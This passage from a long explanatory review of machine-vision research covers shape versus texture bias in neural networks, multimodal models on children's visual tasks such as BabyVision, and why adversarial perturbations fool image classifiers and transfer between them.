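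Other factors had smaller effects. Some kinds of self-supervised learning raised shape bias and others lowered it. Networks designed to resemble the primate visual system and networks that used attention instead of convolution had about as much texture bias as ordinary ones. Hermann and colleagues could also extract more shape information from a network's later layers than its classifications reflected. A network that labels the wrinkled cat "elephant" may therefore represent the cat's shape but give it little weight.

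All of these improvements came from altering still photographs, and no network had to move or handle anything. People see objects under far more varied lighting than professional photographers use, and colour distortion crudely imitates that variety. The results support the claim that richer data would narrow this particular gap.

### Children and new nouns

The term "shape bias" comes from research on how children learn words. An adult shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it an invented name such as "dax", and asks which of several other objects is also a dax. Young children tend to pick one with the same shape, even if it differs in size or material. Barbara Landau and colleagues described this preference in 1988.

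Samuel Ritter and colleagues adapted the procedure for networks in 2017. They compared a network's internal responses to a picture of an object with its responses to two other pictures, one with the same shape in a different colour and one with the same colour but a different shape. The responses were more similar when the pictures shared a shape than when they shared a colour, and Ritter and colleagues concluded that the networks had a shape bias like children's. Hossein Hosseini and colleagues reported contrary evidence the following year.

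The 2017 result is compatible with texture bias, because a network can give more weight to shape than to colour, and more to texture than to either. The tasks also differ, since the child has to extend a new word from a single example, while a network in a cue-conflict test chooses among categories it has learned from about a thousand photographs each.

By six months of age, infants can group objects by silhouette alone, so they don't acquire this ability by learning names. Learning names could still teach them that an object's shape is usually a good guide to its name. Training that imitates the early development of infants' sight can also strengthen shape bias in neural networks.

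### Criticism of the cue-conflict test

A low shape bias is informative only if both cues are visible in the picture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the standard images do not show both. For example, when a keyboard is covered in elephant skin, the keyboard is hardly visible. The method of making the images also defines shape and texture by a network's internal responses, which are not guaranteed to match what people mean by the words.

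Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in a sample of the images. Agreement among them, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. This casts some doubt on the human shape bias of 95.9 per cent, because people may often have chosen the shape when they couldn't recognise the texture. However, the difficulty of recognising the textures does not explain why networks chose the texture in the same images.

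Restricting the list of permitted answers also creates a problem. If a network ranks "rabbit" first among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, but the test uses a short list without rabbits, the test counts the network's highest-ranked category on that list as its answer. When Kim and colleagues restricted the answers, convolutional networks identified the shape in 20 per cent of images and the texture in 30 per cent. With the full list, the figures were 4 and 21 per cent.

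As an alternative, the team made 6,000 pictures that each contain only shape or only texture cues. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, are easy to recognise by shape, and another ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, by texture. Each picture's score is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct category, so first place scores 1 and second place scores a half. The average over the shape pictures measures sensitivity to shape, and the average over the texture pictures measures sensitivity to texture. Separate averages distinguish a network that is poor at both from one that is good at both, which the earlier measure could not do.

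On these pictures, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had almost no preference between shape and texture, with texture accounting for 49 per cent of its combined score, compared with a texture bias of 77 per cent on the cue-conflict images. More accurate networks were usually more sensitive to both cues. However, a network could recognise black hourglasses and close-ups of coral equally well and still rely on the fur when a picture contains both fur and an outline, which is what the cue-conflict images test. Kim and colleagues also chose categories whose shape or texture is especially distinctive, which is less true of cats and cars.

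The choice of test also affects whether large models appear to prefer shape. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP. Of three OpenCLIP vision transformers trained on 2 billion captioned pictures, only one showed a statistically clear preference on the cue-conflict images, but all three clearly preferred shape on the new ones. Three transformers from DINOv2, a family trained without labels on 142 million images, preferred shape on both tests. There is thus good evidence that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way are biased towards texture, at least when cues compete, but this is a poor description of neural networks in general.

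### Preferring shape and representing a whole shape

A network could classify every cue-conflict image by shape without representing the shape as a whole. For example, it might detect a pointed ear, a curved back and the tip of a tail, and answer "cat" whenever all of these are somewhere in the picture. These features are pieces of outline, so the network is using shape, but it would give the same answer if the tail were attached to the forehead. Shape bias therefore doesn't measure whether a network is sensitive to the arrangement of the parts, which is called global or configural shape.

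Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested this by altering the outlines of objects in two ways. In some pictures they kept the local pieces of contour but disrupted the overall shape. People's accuracy on these fell to 28 per cent, while networks gave them the same labels as before. In others they kept the overall shape but changed the contour locally, roughly like redrawing a smooth outline with a jagged line. People had no difficulty with these, but the networks could no longer classify them correctly. In *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification* (2020), the same researchers retrained parts of existing networks on simple shape tasks and again concluded that the networks picked up fragments of contour without the spatial relations between them.

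Scrambling an outline can leave obvious breaks and stray pieces. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, altered animal silhouettes more gently, taking each animal apart and putting it back together the wrong way round. They nicknamed the results Frankensteins, which Elder described in a York University summary as having "all the right local features, but in the wrong places". The alteration made people less accurate, but not the networks. Training methods and designs intended to make networks more like the brain did not make them sensitive to configuration either.

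Ignoring how the parts are arranged is reasonable if the only task is to name the animal. A rearranged bear is still more like a bear than like anything else on the list, so a network that ignores the arrangement will name more of these bears correctly. This rarely causes errors on ordinary photographs, because nearly all the bears in a training set have their heads in the right place. York University's summary therefore recommends looking at tasks other than recognition. To pick up a mug, for example, a person has to know where the handle is in relation to the rest of it.

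### Joining up broken outlines

People readily see a row of separate strokes as a continuous outline, an ability vision scientists call contour integration. It requires relating pieces that lie some distance apart, so it tests the perception of global shape more directly than a choice between texture and outline does.

Herzog and Schrimpf (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, broke the outlines of objects into fragments and varied how much of each outline remained. They tested 50 people and more than 1,000 networks (1,038, according to a 2026 conference summary from the same laboratory, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*). People were accurate even when few fragments were left, and improved as more were added. Most of the networks did barely better than guessing, which would be right about 8 per cent of the time with the 12 categories used.

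Some fragments were short strokes that followed the direction of the outline, and others were marks with no direction. People recognised objects better from the strokes, presumably because the direction of one stroke helps predict where the next will be. Networks that shared this advantage also recognised more of the fragmented objects. The advantage was larger in networks trained on more images, and networks trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human accuracy.

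Networks trained on more data often differ in size and design too, so that comparison can't show that the extra images were responsible. The team found better evidence about cause when they trained networks specifically to integrate contours, which produced a high shape bias. A preference for shape may therefore come at least partly from the ability to put an outline together.

### Current networks on solid objects and silhouettes

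An outline is only part of an object's shape. The outline of a mug seen from an odd angle may tell a viewer little, while the shading inside still shows that the mug is hollow. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, researchers put the wrong textures on computer models of objects and generated 120,000 images from many viewpoints, some with shading and some without.

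When only the external outline was available, five of the best networks identified the shape in 35 per cent of images and the texture in 27 per cent. By the usual measure, that is a shape bias of about 56 per cent, a slight preference for shape. People told to name the shape did so correctly in 87 per cent of images, and people told to name the texture did so in 56 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the networks received no such instructions. But even if all the networks' texture answers are added to their shape answers, the total is only 62 per cent, so their main difficulty with these pictures was recognising the shapes at all.

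A September 2026 study in *iScience* tested more than 200 networks of many designs. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Mensch besser als KI*, a news-agency report. Some pictures became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of the object, which kept its inner details but destroyed the large outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of success and failure across all conditions, and all did worse than people when only the overall silhouette could identify the object. Models trained on both images and text were more like people overall, but lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

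In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most networks failed, giving cats and butterflies labels such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" and "window screen". These labels have some basis, since a cat full of crosses does contain a grid, and a network with a fixed list of categories cannot answer "a cat filled with crosses". But they show that a small repeated pattern can still dominate a network's answer, eight years after the first cue-conflict tests.

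### Whether the fault lies in the design or the data

One explanation is that small filters and forward-only signals make local patterns the easiest thing for these networks to use. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that texture bias comes from this design, and that neither more data nor altered training pictures will remove it. Kayyam concludes that vision systems need new designs that combine information over the whole image and represent relations between parts.

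This is hard to reconcile with the training experiments if it is a claim about preference. ResNet-50 switched from classifying mainly by texture to classifying mainly by shape when only its training changed. The experiments with Navon figures also showed that convolutional networks can learn to recognise a large shape made of small ones when the task requires it.

Kayyam's case is stronger for global shape. Stylised training makes a network use outlines more, but a network can use more pieces of outline without learning how they fit together. Baker and Elder's changes to training did not make networks sensitive to how the pieces were arranged. Even here, the design does not seem to be an absolute barrier. Doshi (2025) found that standard feed-forward convolutional networks do not integrate contours after ordinary training in object recognition, which does not require it, but can learn to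 when trained further on contour integration.

A network's design affects how readily it learns about shape. Kim and colleagues compared several kinds of transformer trained the same way, and found that those that combined small regions into progressively larger ones were more sensitive to shape than the plain vision transformer. The Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way humans* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that recognise three-dimensional shapes. A team removed components of these networks to see which ones mattered, and the critical one was hierarchical abstraction, the step-by-step combination of local parts into larger wholes.

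The effects of design and experience are hardest to separate when learners differ in how much data they need. The networks that came close to people at joining broken outlines had trained on about 5 billion images, while a child needs far less. She might have inborn structure that makes outlines easy to learn, or her experience might be more informative per image, such as when she watches one mug turn around in her hands. Tests with cue-conflict pictures and broken outlines can't distinguish between these explanations, because they test learners only after they have learned.

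## Multimodal models on visual tasks that young children can do

Multimodal models take in images and text. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, named objects in unusual poses as well as people did in the experiment described earlier. Because these models answer in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories, researchers can also give them puzzles that an image classifier could not attempt, such as following a line through a tangle.

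### Why these models are a different kind of evidence

Most multimodal models have two main parts. An image encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the picture into lists of numbers called visual tokens. A language model then processes these tokens together with the words of the question and writes an answer. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and some can use tools, such as one that crops and enlarges part of the picture.

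A wrong answer can come from any of these stages, so a low score does not by itself show that the encoder missed something. Wrong answers are also hard to trace to the training data, because companies disclose little about it. Geirhos and colleagues could retrain a ResNet-50 on restyled pictures and attribute the change in its answers to those pictures, but nobody outside Google can do the same with Gemini. Tests of released models can therefore show that a gap exists, and sometimes which part of the system causes it, but they are poor evidence about what kind of experience would close the gap.

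### BabyVision

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests visual skills that children develop early and that need little language. The team took its task types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, and created 388 tasks in four categories. Fine-grained discrimination includes finding the one tiger that differs from the others in a grid of 49. Visual tracking includes following tangled lines, and spatial perception includes counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. In pattern recognition, the solver works out the rule behind a series of shapes. The team discarded pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer.

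Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, did the whole test. The models included the best available in January 2026.

| Category | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 92.3% | 46.2% | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Visual tracking | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% | 13.7% |
| Spatial perception | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 12.8% |
| Pattern recognition | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% | 17.0% |
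| All tasks | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Adults counted the blocks correctly every time, but no model was right more than 20.5 per cent of the time. On one type of line-tracing task, Gemini scored 83.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero.

The team also gave a shorter, 20-task version to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, who had one 45-minute lesson to finish. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate scores, taken from the team's chart, of 40 per cent for three-year-olds, 65 per cent for six-year-olds and 88 per cent for twelve-year-olds. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45 per cent on this version, and most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

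Three-year-olds got an average of about 8 tasks right out of 20, which doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that even children this young solve such tasks effortlessly. Gemini's lead over the youngest group is a single task. The questions in the full test also average about 26 words, so a three-year-old may fail because she hasn't understood what to do. The six-year-olds' lead of about 20 points over the best model is more convincing evidence of a gap.

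### How a description can lose the contour

One BabyVision task shows a honeycomb with a piece missing and four candidate pieces, A to D. The right answer is B, and Gemini 3 Pro chose D. A person can solve the puzzle by imagining each piece in the gap and checking whether the edges meet. Gemini's written reasoning instead compared descriptions of the pieces, such as a hexagon sticking out of A, a "shoulder" on B and a narrow "neck" on D, with a description of the gap.

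Suppose two of the pieces have a step on the right-hand side, but one step is a cell lower than the other. The phrase "a shoulder on the right" fits both. If the model's later reasoning relies on that phrase, it can't recover the difference in height that decides the answer.

Chen and colleagues call this the verbalisation bottleneck, and think it explains failures in all four categories. Their explanation is a little too simple. Visual tokens are lists of numbers, not words, and the language model can still use them while it writes. Words can also describe some shapes exactly. If the honeycomb pieces consist of whole cells, a list of the filled cells in each row would identify the right piece, although a smooth curve would be much harder to describe. And a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of how it reached its answer.

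The team's other experiments give the idea mixed support. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 per cent, but its score on visual tracking fell slightly, from 10.8 to 9.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training mainly encouraged longer written reasoning, which helps little with following a line. But three image generators that had to mark their solutions on the pictures, instead of answering in words, also did poorly. The best got 18.3 per cent of 280 tasks right, and all three scored zero on mazes. This is only weak evidence against the verbalisation bottleneck, because image generators differ from the models that answered in words.

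### Scores later in 2026

The January scores are already out of date. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models in November, each at its highest reasoning setting. It also tested two changes to how the pictures are presented, without retraining the models. One resizes the whole picture before the encoder processes it, enlarging it more if it contains a lot of fine detail. The other changes the zoom tool so that whenever the model zooms in on a detail, it receives the whole picture again along with the enlarged detail.

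| Model | Standard picture | Resized picture | Ordinary zoom tool | Resized picture, and zoom with the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 74% | 59% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 47% | 71% | 57% | 78% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 40% | 60% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34% | 48% | 43% | 59% |

Adults, at 94 per cent, still score higher than every model, but the gap for Kimi K3 has shrunk to about 13 points. Nobody has given the newer models and the children the same 20 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored similarly on the short and full tests, which suggests that they are about equally difficult. If so, Kimi K3 with both aids would score between the six-year-olds and the twelve-year-olds.

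Kimi K3 is probably not the best current model at this kind of task. In a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, models compare photographs of wrongly assembled IKEA furniture with the instructions to find the mistake. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*, a Chinese news report from September 2026, says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 80 per cent, while the leading model ten months earlier scored 28 per cent. Kimi K3 was about seven months behind the leaders.

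The BabyVision puzzles have been public since January, so some of the improvement may come from companies training newer models on similar ones. That cannot explain the differences within a row of the table, though, because all the results in a row come from the same trained model.

### Where the information is lost

A low score on BabyVision has at least three possible explanations. The encoder may fail to represent the details needed for the task, the language model may fail to use what the encoder represents, or the model may have had little training on puzzles of this kind.

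Enlarging the pictures gives the clearest evidence about the encoder. It adds no information but spreads each detail over more visual tokens. This alone closed about half the gap between adults and the two best models in the table. As with Wolff and colleagues' blurred pictures, the change gave the models no new knowledge of objects.

Zhan and colleagues also examined how Qwen 3.8's encoder represents pairs of striped patterns that are identical except that the light and dark stripes have swapped places. After the encoder's first step, the internal numbers for the two patterns were clearly different. In its final visual tokens, the numbers for finely striped pairs were almost the same. A language model that receives nearly identical tokens for two pictures has little chance of telling them apart, however well it reasons.

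Other information reaches the language model, but the model doesn't use it. The team made pictures of 6 to 20 objects in a row that always spanned ten visual tokens. They trained a simple linear classifier to read the number of objects from the tokens, and it was right on every test picture. The language model received the same tokens but was right at least 93 per cent of the time with fewer than ten objects, 27 per cent with ten, and never with more than ten.

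This is good evidence, with some reservations, that information is lost between the encoder and the language model. The classifier had trained on very similar pictures and had only seven possible answers, whereas the language model could have given any number. The classifier may also have relied on how crowded the row was, which it could do even if the tokens didn't distinguish individual objects. The experiment covered only one model.

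A change to the zoom tool also suggests that models have trouble using the visual information they receive. Zooming in makes a detail clearer but removes the surroundings that show where it is. On 50 BabyVision pictures, a model had to locate an enlarged detail in the scene. It succeeded 72 per cent of the time when it also had the whole picture, and 40 to 58 per cent of the time when it had only the enlarged detail.

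Unfamiliarity with the puzzles seems to be a smaller part of the problem. Training on 1,400 similar puzzles raised the small Qwen model's score by less than 5 points, while resizing the pictures raised the newer models' scores by 15 to 24 points on the same questions. The training result comes from one weak model, so a stronger one might gain more from training.

Longer reasoning can help a lot once the model has a suitable picture. With both of the team's changes in place, going from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised Kimi K3's score from 58 to 81 per cent and Qwen 3.8's from 69 to 78 per cent. Kimi K3's gain is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the verbalisation bottleneck, in which putting a picture into words permanently loses the answer.

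### Other tests with human scores

BLINK is a 2024 collection of classic vision problems that need no specialist knowledge. According to Chen and colleagues, people score 95.7 per cent on it. Kimi K3 scored 85 per cent in the November tests, and 89 per cent with resizing and the improved zoom tool. The remaining gap is fairly small, though the comparison is approximate because the people and the model may have answered different selections of the questions.

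The gap is much larger on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test from Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian. People can usually answer its 522 questions about photographs and video clips at a glance. One is whether a car will fit between two parked cars. A Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), gives the human score as 93.1 per cent and the median of 25 models as 30.9 per cent. The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 55.4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Some questions concern people's intentions, or who holds unspoken authority in a room, so the test covers much more than basic perception.

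Scale Labs examined more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94 per cent of them to failures of vision and 5 per cent to faulty reasoning. More reasoning did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, and cropping the pictures made very little difference. The remedies that worked on BabyVision therefore do not work on every visual test. Evidence from Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, is consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60 and 59 per cent, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often.

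### Embodied learning

Six-year-olds have handled objects such as blocks and the models have not, but the two differ in many other ways, any of which could explain the low scores about as well. In the resizing experiment, Kimi K3's score on BabyVision rose from 55 to 74 per cent without any more experience of handling objects, so a large part of the gap had another immediate cause.

A high score would not settle whether learning through interaction matters either, because people outside the company could not be sure that the model learned only from pictures and text. The company may also have trained it on recordings from robots or through practice in simulated environments, and may have used reinforcement learning to teach it when to zoom in. Choosing where to zoom gives a model limited control over what it sees, so a model trained on the results of its own choices is not an entirely passive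 learner. To test whether control matters, researchers need learners whose experience they know or can control.

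## Why small perturbations fool a network and carry over to others

The images in the earlier tests were hard for reasons that people could see, such as blur, an odd viewpoint or the wrong texture. An adversarial perturbation makes an image hard for a network for no reason that people can see. Explanations differ on whether the cause is the photographs that networks learn from or the way networks store what they learn, and therefore on how much it would help to improve the data.

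### Computing a perturbation

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Let x stand for the numbers that make up the image, each between 0 and 1, y for the correct label, L for the loss and δ for the change to the image. The attack is then a constrained optimisation problem:

find the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

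The budget ε limits the size of the change, which can be measured in different ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each photograph is made up of 3,072 numbers, so a common L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 0.009 to every number, or larger changes to fewer numbers.

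An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer, such as "clock" for the elephant photograph. The program then minimises the loss for "clock" instead of maximising the loss for "elephant".

Finding the best δ for a deep network is impractical, so programs approximate it. The fast gradient sign method works out whether slightly increasing each number would raise or lower the loss, then changes every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and shrinks the total change back to the limit whenever it goes over.

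Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so researchers estimate it by running several strong attacks and counting the images that the network still gets right. A better attack could lower this estimate.

### How small changes add up

In 2015, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly over short distances. The simplest case is a score that is just a weighted sum of the image's numbers:

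score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A perturbation changes this score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. If no number may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from raising every number that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every number that has a negative weight by ε. Every term in the sum is then positive, and

increase = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose an image has 150,528 numbers, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each term adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together they add about 15. Under the softmax formula, this multiplies the ratio of the category's probability to any other category's by about 3.3 million.

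If the changes are the same size but have random signs, most of them cancel out. The typical effect is 0.0001 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.04. This explains how a network can tolerate visible random noise and still fail on a much fainter change computed to fool it.

The linear account is incomplete. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, note that some attacks succeed where the linear approximation breaks down, and that less linear networks have not turned out to be more robust. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why perturbations carry over to other networks. If the signs of a second network's weights were unrelated to those of the first, a perturbation computed on the first would work no better than random noise on the second, moving its score by about 0.04. But the two networks would not need to be very similar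 for the perturbation to carry over. If the signs matched for 60 per cent of the inputs, the second network's score would rise by about 3, making the category about 20 times as probable relative to any other.

### Why a perturbation transfers

A network's decision boundary is the set of points at which its answer changes from one category to another. A perturbation transfers from one network to another if it moves the image across both networks' boundaries. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distances between the boundaries of several programs that classify handwritten digits. Starting from a test image, they moved in a straight line towards an image of a different digit, an adversarial example or a random point, and recorded where each program's answer changed.

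In most cases, the two programs' boundaries were closer to each other than to the original image. For one pair of neural networks, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. The attacks had a length of 5, which was more than enough to cross both. As the linear account predicts, the boundaries were much further away in random directions.

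An average of 44 mutually perpendicular perturbation directions fooled one simple network, and about 25 of them also fooled another. For a pair of convolutional networks, the figures were 15 and 2, so different networks may share only a small part of their weaknesses.

One direction that many classifiers share comes directly from the data. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average image of a handwritten 3 and the average image of a 7, and used it to shift each test image a short way towards the other digit. People could still read the digits, although a faint trace of the other number appeared in some.

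| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Simple neural network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The team computed this perturbation without using any of the classifiers, but it affected all of them because they all relied partly on the difference between the averages. The convolutional network was the least affected, which suggests that this direction explains less about the kind of network used for photographs.

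Two vulnerable classifiers can have different weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by adding a clue to two pixels in the middle of each digit. In every 3, one pixel was positive and the other negative, and in every 7, the two had the same sign. Neither pixel alone identifies the digit, so a linear classifier cannot use the clue. A quadratic classifier can, because it can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit. Before the clue was added, perturbations transferred between the two classifiers more than 60 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the linear classifier still failed on ordinary perturbations and the quadratic one failed when the team altered the signs of the two pixels, but neither attack worked on the other classifier. A perturbation therefore transfers only if it changes patterns that both classifiers rely on.

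### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on the same fragile patterns because those patterns are really there in the photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Each feature is scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one over the whole collection. With two categories, the label y can be +1 for mugs and −1 for bowls. A feature is ρ-useful if

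E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero,

where E means the average over all the images. This says that the feature tends to be positive for mugs and negative for bowls. A feature is γ-robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change that the budget allows:

E[min y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero,

where the minimum is over all the allowed changes δ. A non-robust feature, in their terms, is useful on ordinary images but not robustly useful.

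Suppose two patterns separate mugs from bowls equally well, with y f(x) averaging 0.4 for both. One is coarse, such as the outline of a handle, and its strength varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 10. The other is a fine pattern that people don't notice, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An L2 budget of 0.5 can change the strength of either by up to 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a change of 0.05 for the coarse pattern and 1 for the fine one. In the worst case, the average falls to 0.35 for the coarse pattern and −0.6 for the fine one, which then indicates the wrong category.

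Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between these patterns, because both lower the loss equally well. Ilyas and colleagues also proved that, in a simple case with two overlapping clouds of data points, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between how much the data vary in each direction and how the attacker measures distance. For a given total amount of variation, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction.

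### Adversarial training

Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features. At each step, the program attacks the current network, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. It looks for weights that minimise

E[max L(x + δ, y)],

the average loss under the worst allowed changes.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether they could get some of the same benefit by changing only the images. For each training photograph, they recorded the values in the last layer before the output of an adversarially trained network. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until the network produced nearly the same values, and gave the result the training photograph's label. The rebuilt images contained mainly the features that this network used. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they repeated the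 procedure with images rebuilt from an ordinary network.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training made the network far more robust but slightly less accurate on unaltered photographs. A new network trained on the rebuilt images, without any attacks during training, gained about half as much robustness at the smaller budget. This is good evidence that vulnerability depends on the data. However, making those images required an adversarially trained network, so the result doesn't show that any natural collection of pictures would have the same effect.

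Early adversarial training was less effective than it appeared. When Tramèr and colleagues applied it to the second of their two neural networks, the distance between the networks' boundaries grew only from 0.32 to 0.63. Perturbations of length 5 from the first network, which had no adversarial training, could still cross both boundaries. The training had mostly disrupted the calculations attackers use to find a good direction, and had barely moved the second network's boundary.

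### An experiment with the wrong labels

If non-robust features help to identify objects, a network should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and choosing a new label for each one. They altered each photograph with 100 steps of a targeted attack to make the network give the new label, then assigned that label to the altered image. A photograph of a cat, for instance, might still look like a cat to people but be labelled "deer". They trained a new network from scratch on only these mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

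In one version, the team chose the new labels at random, so the visible objects gave almost no information about them. In the other, they gave every category the label of the next one on the list, so all cats were labelled as deer. A network that learned from the visible objects in the second version would label real cats as deer and get almost everything wrong in the final test.

| Images and labels used in training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad categories |
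|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, each category moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 11 per cent on the nine ImageNet categories. The new network had learned to recognise deer from images that looked like cats. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of deer, rather than merely exploiting quirks of the first network.

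The result also suggests that perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns. The team trained networks of five designs on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with perturbations computed on the ResNet-50, as expected if they pick up its fragile patterns more readily. With only five designs, though, the relationship could have other causes.

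### Objections and overlapping features

Preetum Nakkiran showed that some perturbations are specific to one network. He constructed perturbations that fooled the network they were made for but didn't transfer to others, and a network trained on them didn't learn to classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result. They claim that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability and don't rule out others.

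Gabriel Goh raised two further problems. One is that a perturbation towards "deer" may slightly change the robust features too, so the network trained on random labels could have learned a little from those. He found that this leakage accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. The version that turns all cats into deer also guards against it, because the robust features there mostly point to the wrong answer.

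His other objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature includes features whose fragile part carries no information. For example, adding the output of a reliable handle detector to that of a detector for some meaningless fine pattern would give a feature that is useful because of the handle and fragile because of the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition includes such features, but point out that perturbing them would not have taught the new network to recognise real photographs.

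Robust and non-robust features may also overlap. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people see, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They trained networks on mislabelled images and tested them on rebuilt images in which only robust features were useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would do no better than guessing.

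With random labels, the network got 22 per cent of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images right in one typical test, and 25 per cent of those from nine ImageNet categories. In the stricter version, which moved each category's label to another category, a second network got 13 and 22 per cent right. Without any overlap, the second network should do worse than guessing, because the robust features would lead it to the wrong categories. The evidence for overlap is fairly strong for ImageNet but weaker for CIFAR-10, where 13 per cent is close to the 10 per cent expected by chance.

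Springer and colleagues also found that networks share more of their slightly robust features than of their most fragile ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 58 per cent of images rebuilt from another ordinary network, but 80 per cent of those rebuilt from a slightly robust one. Targeted perturbations rarely transferred when the team computed them on an ordinary network. They transferred much more often from a slightly robust one, although too much robustness made them transfer less often. This refines the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, because the features that transfer best are apparently not the most fragile.

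### Features that share the same units

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with each other. Suppose a network has one unit to store two features, a handle and fur. The unit's value could be the strength of the handle minus the strength of the fur. This works well for ordinary photographs, because objects with handles rarely have fur. A mug with a clear handle might give a value of 1. If an attacker adds faint fur-like patterns with a total strength of 0.8, the value falls to 0.2, and the network loses most of its evidence for a handle even though the handle has not changed.

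In a large network, each feature may overlap slightly with many others. The attack would then work by making many small effects add up, as in the linear case. Suppose a perturbation adds 0.05 to each of 100 features, and a tenth of each addition spills over into the feature for "clock". That feature then rises by 0.5. In an ordinary photograph, only a few of the 100 features would be active, so the interference would stay small.

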